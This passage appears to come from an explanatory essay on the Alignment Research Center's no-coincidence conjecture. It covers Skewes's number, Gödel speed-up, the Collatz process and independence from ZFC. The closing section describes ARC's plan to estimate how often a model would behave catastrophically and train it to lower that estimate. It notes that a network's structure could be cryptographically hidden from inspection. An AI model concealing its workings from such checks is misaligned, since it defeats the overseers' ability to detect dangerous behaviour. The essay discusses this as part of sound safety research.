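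His example of a pattern that breaks late is Skewes's number. For every $x$ that anyone has checked, the number of primes up to $x$ is smaller than an estimate called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{li}(x)$. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, Simon DeDeo treats the late first crossing as a possible counterexample to Gowers's principle, since nobody has found a reason for its exact location. He gives $e^{e^{e^{79}}}$ as the best upper bound, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, but that is Stanley Skewes's bound from 1933, which Carter Bays and Richard Hudson lowered to about $1.4 \times 10^{316}$ in 2000.

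The pattern has the same explanation as Chebyshev's bias. The total that $\mathrm{li}(x)$ approximates includes the squares of primes, so the count of primes alone is usually smaller than $\mathrm{li}(x)$. The order reverses only when the fluctuations happen to combine into something larger than this difference. Skewes's number is therefore an example of a pattern that has a reason but ends very late, a possibility Gowers already accepted.

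The example of long proofs comes from Gödel's speed-up theorem. In the language of a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, one can write a sentence stating that it has no proof in that system shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols. If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and the system could prove its negation by checking that proof, so the system would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. The system can prove it by checking every shorter string, but that proof is longer than $10^{100}$ symbols. A stronger system that assumes the first one is consistent can prove it in a few lines.

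Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof, and that $V$ does not have to treat $\pi$ as a proof. The commenter answered that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel sentence. We can test this by trying to construct one for $V$. Suppose a Boolean circuit $D$ reads a string $\pi$ and outputs 1 exactly when $V$ accepts $\pi$ as advice for $D'$, the reversible translation of $D$. Then $D'$ has P exactly when $V$ accepts no advice for it, so $V$ must either miss a circuit with P or accept one without it.

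If $D$ existed for every $V$, no exact verifier could exist, and NP and coNP would differ. But $D$ has far too few gates to carry out $V$'s check of $D'$, which is larger than $D$ and may take $V$ $|D'|^2$ steps to examine. Gödel's sentence avoids this limit because one line of text can refer to proofs of any length, whereas a circuit can only check strings that fit on its input wires. Even if $D$ did exist, $V$ could wrongly accept $D'$, because $D'$ would consist mostly of identity gates and the conjecture allows $V$ to accept all such circuits without further checks.

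DeDeo makes a more careful argument from long proofs. If NP and coNP differ, then for some constant $\epsilon > 0$ there are at least $2^{\epsilon n}$ tautologies of length $n$ without short proofs, and no small set of extra axioms removes them all. He also formulates a weaker version of Gowers's principle, in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. It is then puzzling that mathematicians so often meet truths with good reasons. DeDeo considers two explanations:

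- Good reasons need not lead to short proofs. ARC takes this view, with Chebyshev's bias as its example. DeDeo objects that the principle would then mislead mathematicians, who have little use for a lemma they cannot prove. This matters less to ARC, which wants to estimate how a network behaves and does not need to prove it.
- The principle is a useful habit but false in general. Mathematicians who avoid statements without apparent reasons will rarely meet a counterexample, so their experience will seem to confirm the principle whether or not it is true.

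The second explanation weakens ARC's main argument, because Gowers based his principle on mathematicians' experience. Experiments on randomly chosen circuits would not be biased by mathematicians' taste, which is one reason it would help to know exactly what ARC sampled.

### Truths without explanations

The same commenter also appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that for many simple systems, no method of learning what they will do is faster than running them. According to the commenter, most true statements are like this, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". He agreed that π is probably normal, but he thought that mathematicians study an unusually tidy part of mathematics. As a more typical case, he imagined an arbitrary cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) that takes 15,000 bits to describe and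 is still running after 15,000 steps.

Hilton answers with the standard he applied to P, that a property needs a reason only if it is too improbable to occur by chance in any of the possible cases. If one automaton in a million runs for ever, which is far more than one in $2^{15{,}000}$, then many of the automata with 15,000-bit descriptions would run for ever without any special reason.

The commenter expected the principle to fail for some systems like the Collatz process, which halves even numbers and sends each odd number $x$ to $3x+1$. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. If the halvings behave randomly, each odd number in the sequence is on average about three quarters of the previous one, so we should expect the numbers to fall, and a sequence that grew forever would be surprising. The conjecture could be true without having a proof, and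 this would not violate the no-coincidence principle because its truth would not be a coincidence.

Another commenter voted "false" because, given enough chances, a coincidence should eventually occur. But the number of chances grows too slowly for that here. Under the random-permutation assumption, the expected number of coincidences among circuits of ARC's shape, summed over every size from $n = 16$ upwards, is only about $2^{-1{,}800}$. The sceptic has to argue that this assumption can fail for circuits in ways that no short advice captures.

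### Could the conjecture be unprovable?

ARC thinks that its conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. This is because ARC expects that nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by luck, however implausible that would be. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular $V$ that very likely works.

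To see how a claim about $V$ could be true without a proof, suppose we fix $V$ and explicit limits on its running time and advice length. A finite computation can then check whether $V$ works for any given $n$. It runs every circuit of ARC's shape on every relevant input, and runs $V$ on every circuit with every permitted advice string. At $n = 16$ there are about $2^{92{,}700}$ circuits with $2^{32}$ relevant inputs each, so nobody could carry out this check in practice. The claim that $V$ works at every size has the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture, since both are infinite lists of finite checks.

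If $V$ failed at some size, checking that size would reveal the failure, and the check could be written as a proof in ZFC. So if ZFC cannot disprove that $V$ works, $V$ works. But $V$ could pass every check without any common reason that a proof could use, as Dyson suggested for the reversed digits of powers of two. The $2^{-1{,}800}$ estimate would be a strong reason to believe that $V$ works, but it would not prove anything about any particular circuit. John Conway's *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, which Hilton cites, calls statements with convincing heuristic arguments "probvious".

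The full conjecture is that some $V$ works. If it is false, every $V$ fails at some size. Each failure can be proved separately in ZFC, but there might be no ZFC proof that covers every $V$. The conjecture could therefore be both false and independent of ZFC, so a proof of independence would not by itself show that it is true.

ARC's expectation also depends on why the conjecture is true. If NP equals coNP, or if violating inputs of random circuits are easy to find, someone might prove either and so prove the conjecture. Independence is more plausible if the conjecture is true for the reason ARC favours, that circuits without structure never have P by chance.

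Proving that the conjecture is independent of ZFC would probably be very difficult. Paul Cohen invented a method called forcing to show that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Forcing does not help with this conjecture because it never changes the truth of statements about finite objects such as circuits. Another standard method is to show that a statement implies the consistency of ZFC, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. It is hard to see how a conjecture about random circuits could imply that ZFC is consistent.

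### Unprovable families of circuits

A commenter who had spent time at ARC made a related point, that incompleteness should produce surprising families of circuits with behaviour that cannot be proved. To construct an example, take for each $m$ a circuit that reads $m$ bits and outputs 1 if they encode a ZFC proof that $0 = 1$. If ZFC is consistent, none of these circuits outputs 1, so all their reversible translations have P. ZFC can prove this for any single $m$ by checking all $2^m$ strings, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the general statement for every $m$.

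This family does not refute the conjecture, because the translated circuits are mostly identity gates and $V$ can accept them immediately, without determining whether ZFC is consistent. So a fact about circuits can be unprovable even though $V$ is correct on every one of them.

### Independence is not the same as a lack of known connections

The conjecture is also "independent" in a looser sense, since no standard hypothesis about random formulas or one-way functions is known to settle it. That could change if someone proves that one of these hypotheses implies the conjecture or its negation, whereas independence from ZFC is permanent.

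NP = coNP implies ARC's conjecture, on the reading restricted to circuits without property P. So if the conjecture on this reading is independent of ZFC, then ZFC cannot prove that NP = coNP or that the complexity class P equals NP. It might still prove that NP differs from coNP, or that P differs from NP.

### How much ARC still depends on it

In 2025 ARC called its belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in its overall research agenda, although it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. Replying to a critic of that agenda, Hilton said he was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations of neural networks, but less committed to any particular theory of what such an explanation looks like. He conceded that many outsiders put ARC in the same category as Wolfram, and he wanted ARC to find concrete cases that would either convince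 others of its intuitions or lead it to give them up.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its agenda. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, describes the plan as estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically and then training the model to reduce that estimate. The estimates should be "mechanistic", meaning made without ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

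His example is the average of the Liouville function over all whole numbers up to $2^{30}$. The function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we evaluate it for 1,000 numbers and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, for a sum of 40. Sampling treats the remaining numbers as similar and estimates the average as $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimator assumes that both signs are equally likely and that values at different numbers are unrelated, so it counts each unexamined value as zero and estimates the average as $40/2^{30}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

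The matching sampling principle is the claim that for every architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. ARC has an algorithm that often does better than sampling on simple neural networks. This part of the agenda concerns networks with random weights and does not depend on the no-coincidence conjecture.

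Trained networks are different, because training gives them structure that can make the estimator badly wrong. ARC plans to supply this structure to the estimator as advice. This works only if such advice exists, and for that ARC still relies on the informal no-coincidence principle. One of the account's examples is a random reversible circuit that leaves every input unchanged, which on $N$ wires should happen with probability about $1/(2^N)!$. Jordan's proof shows that deciding whether a circuit does this is coNP-complete, as it is for P.

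The Alignment Research Center researcher's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression, using a quantity called sophistication. This is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object looks typical. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits untouched and scrambles the rest is very unusual among all circuits, but may be typical of circuits with $n$ untouched bits. If the advice specifies that set, the usual probability estimate applies again and gives P a 37% chance.

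The conjecture would guarantee only that the advice exists, and ARC's agenda also requires finding it. If someone hid a network's workings cryptographically, it might be impossible to recover them efficiently from the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. ARC could still hope to explain real networks if the conjecture were false, because the only counterexamples might be a few strange circuits unlike anything ordinary training produces.

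So far, there is little evidence that advice can improve these estimates. The researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks finding good examples in simple models of computation would be "a huge win" and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".
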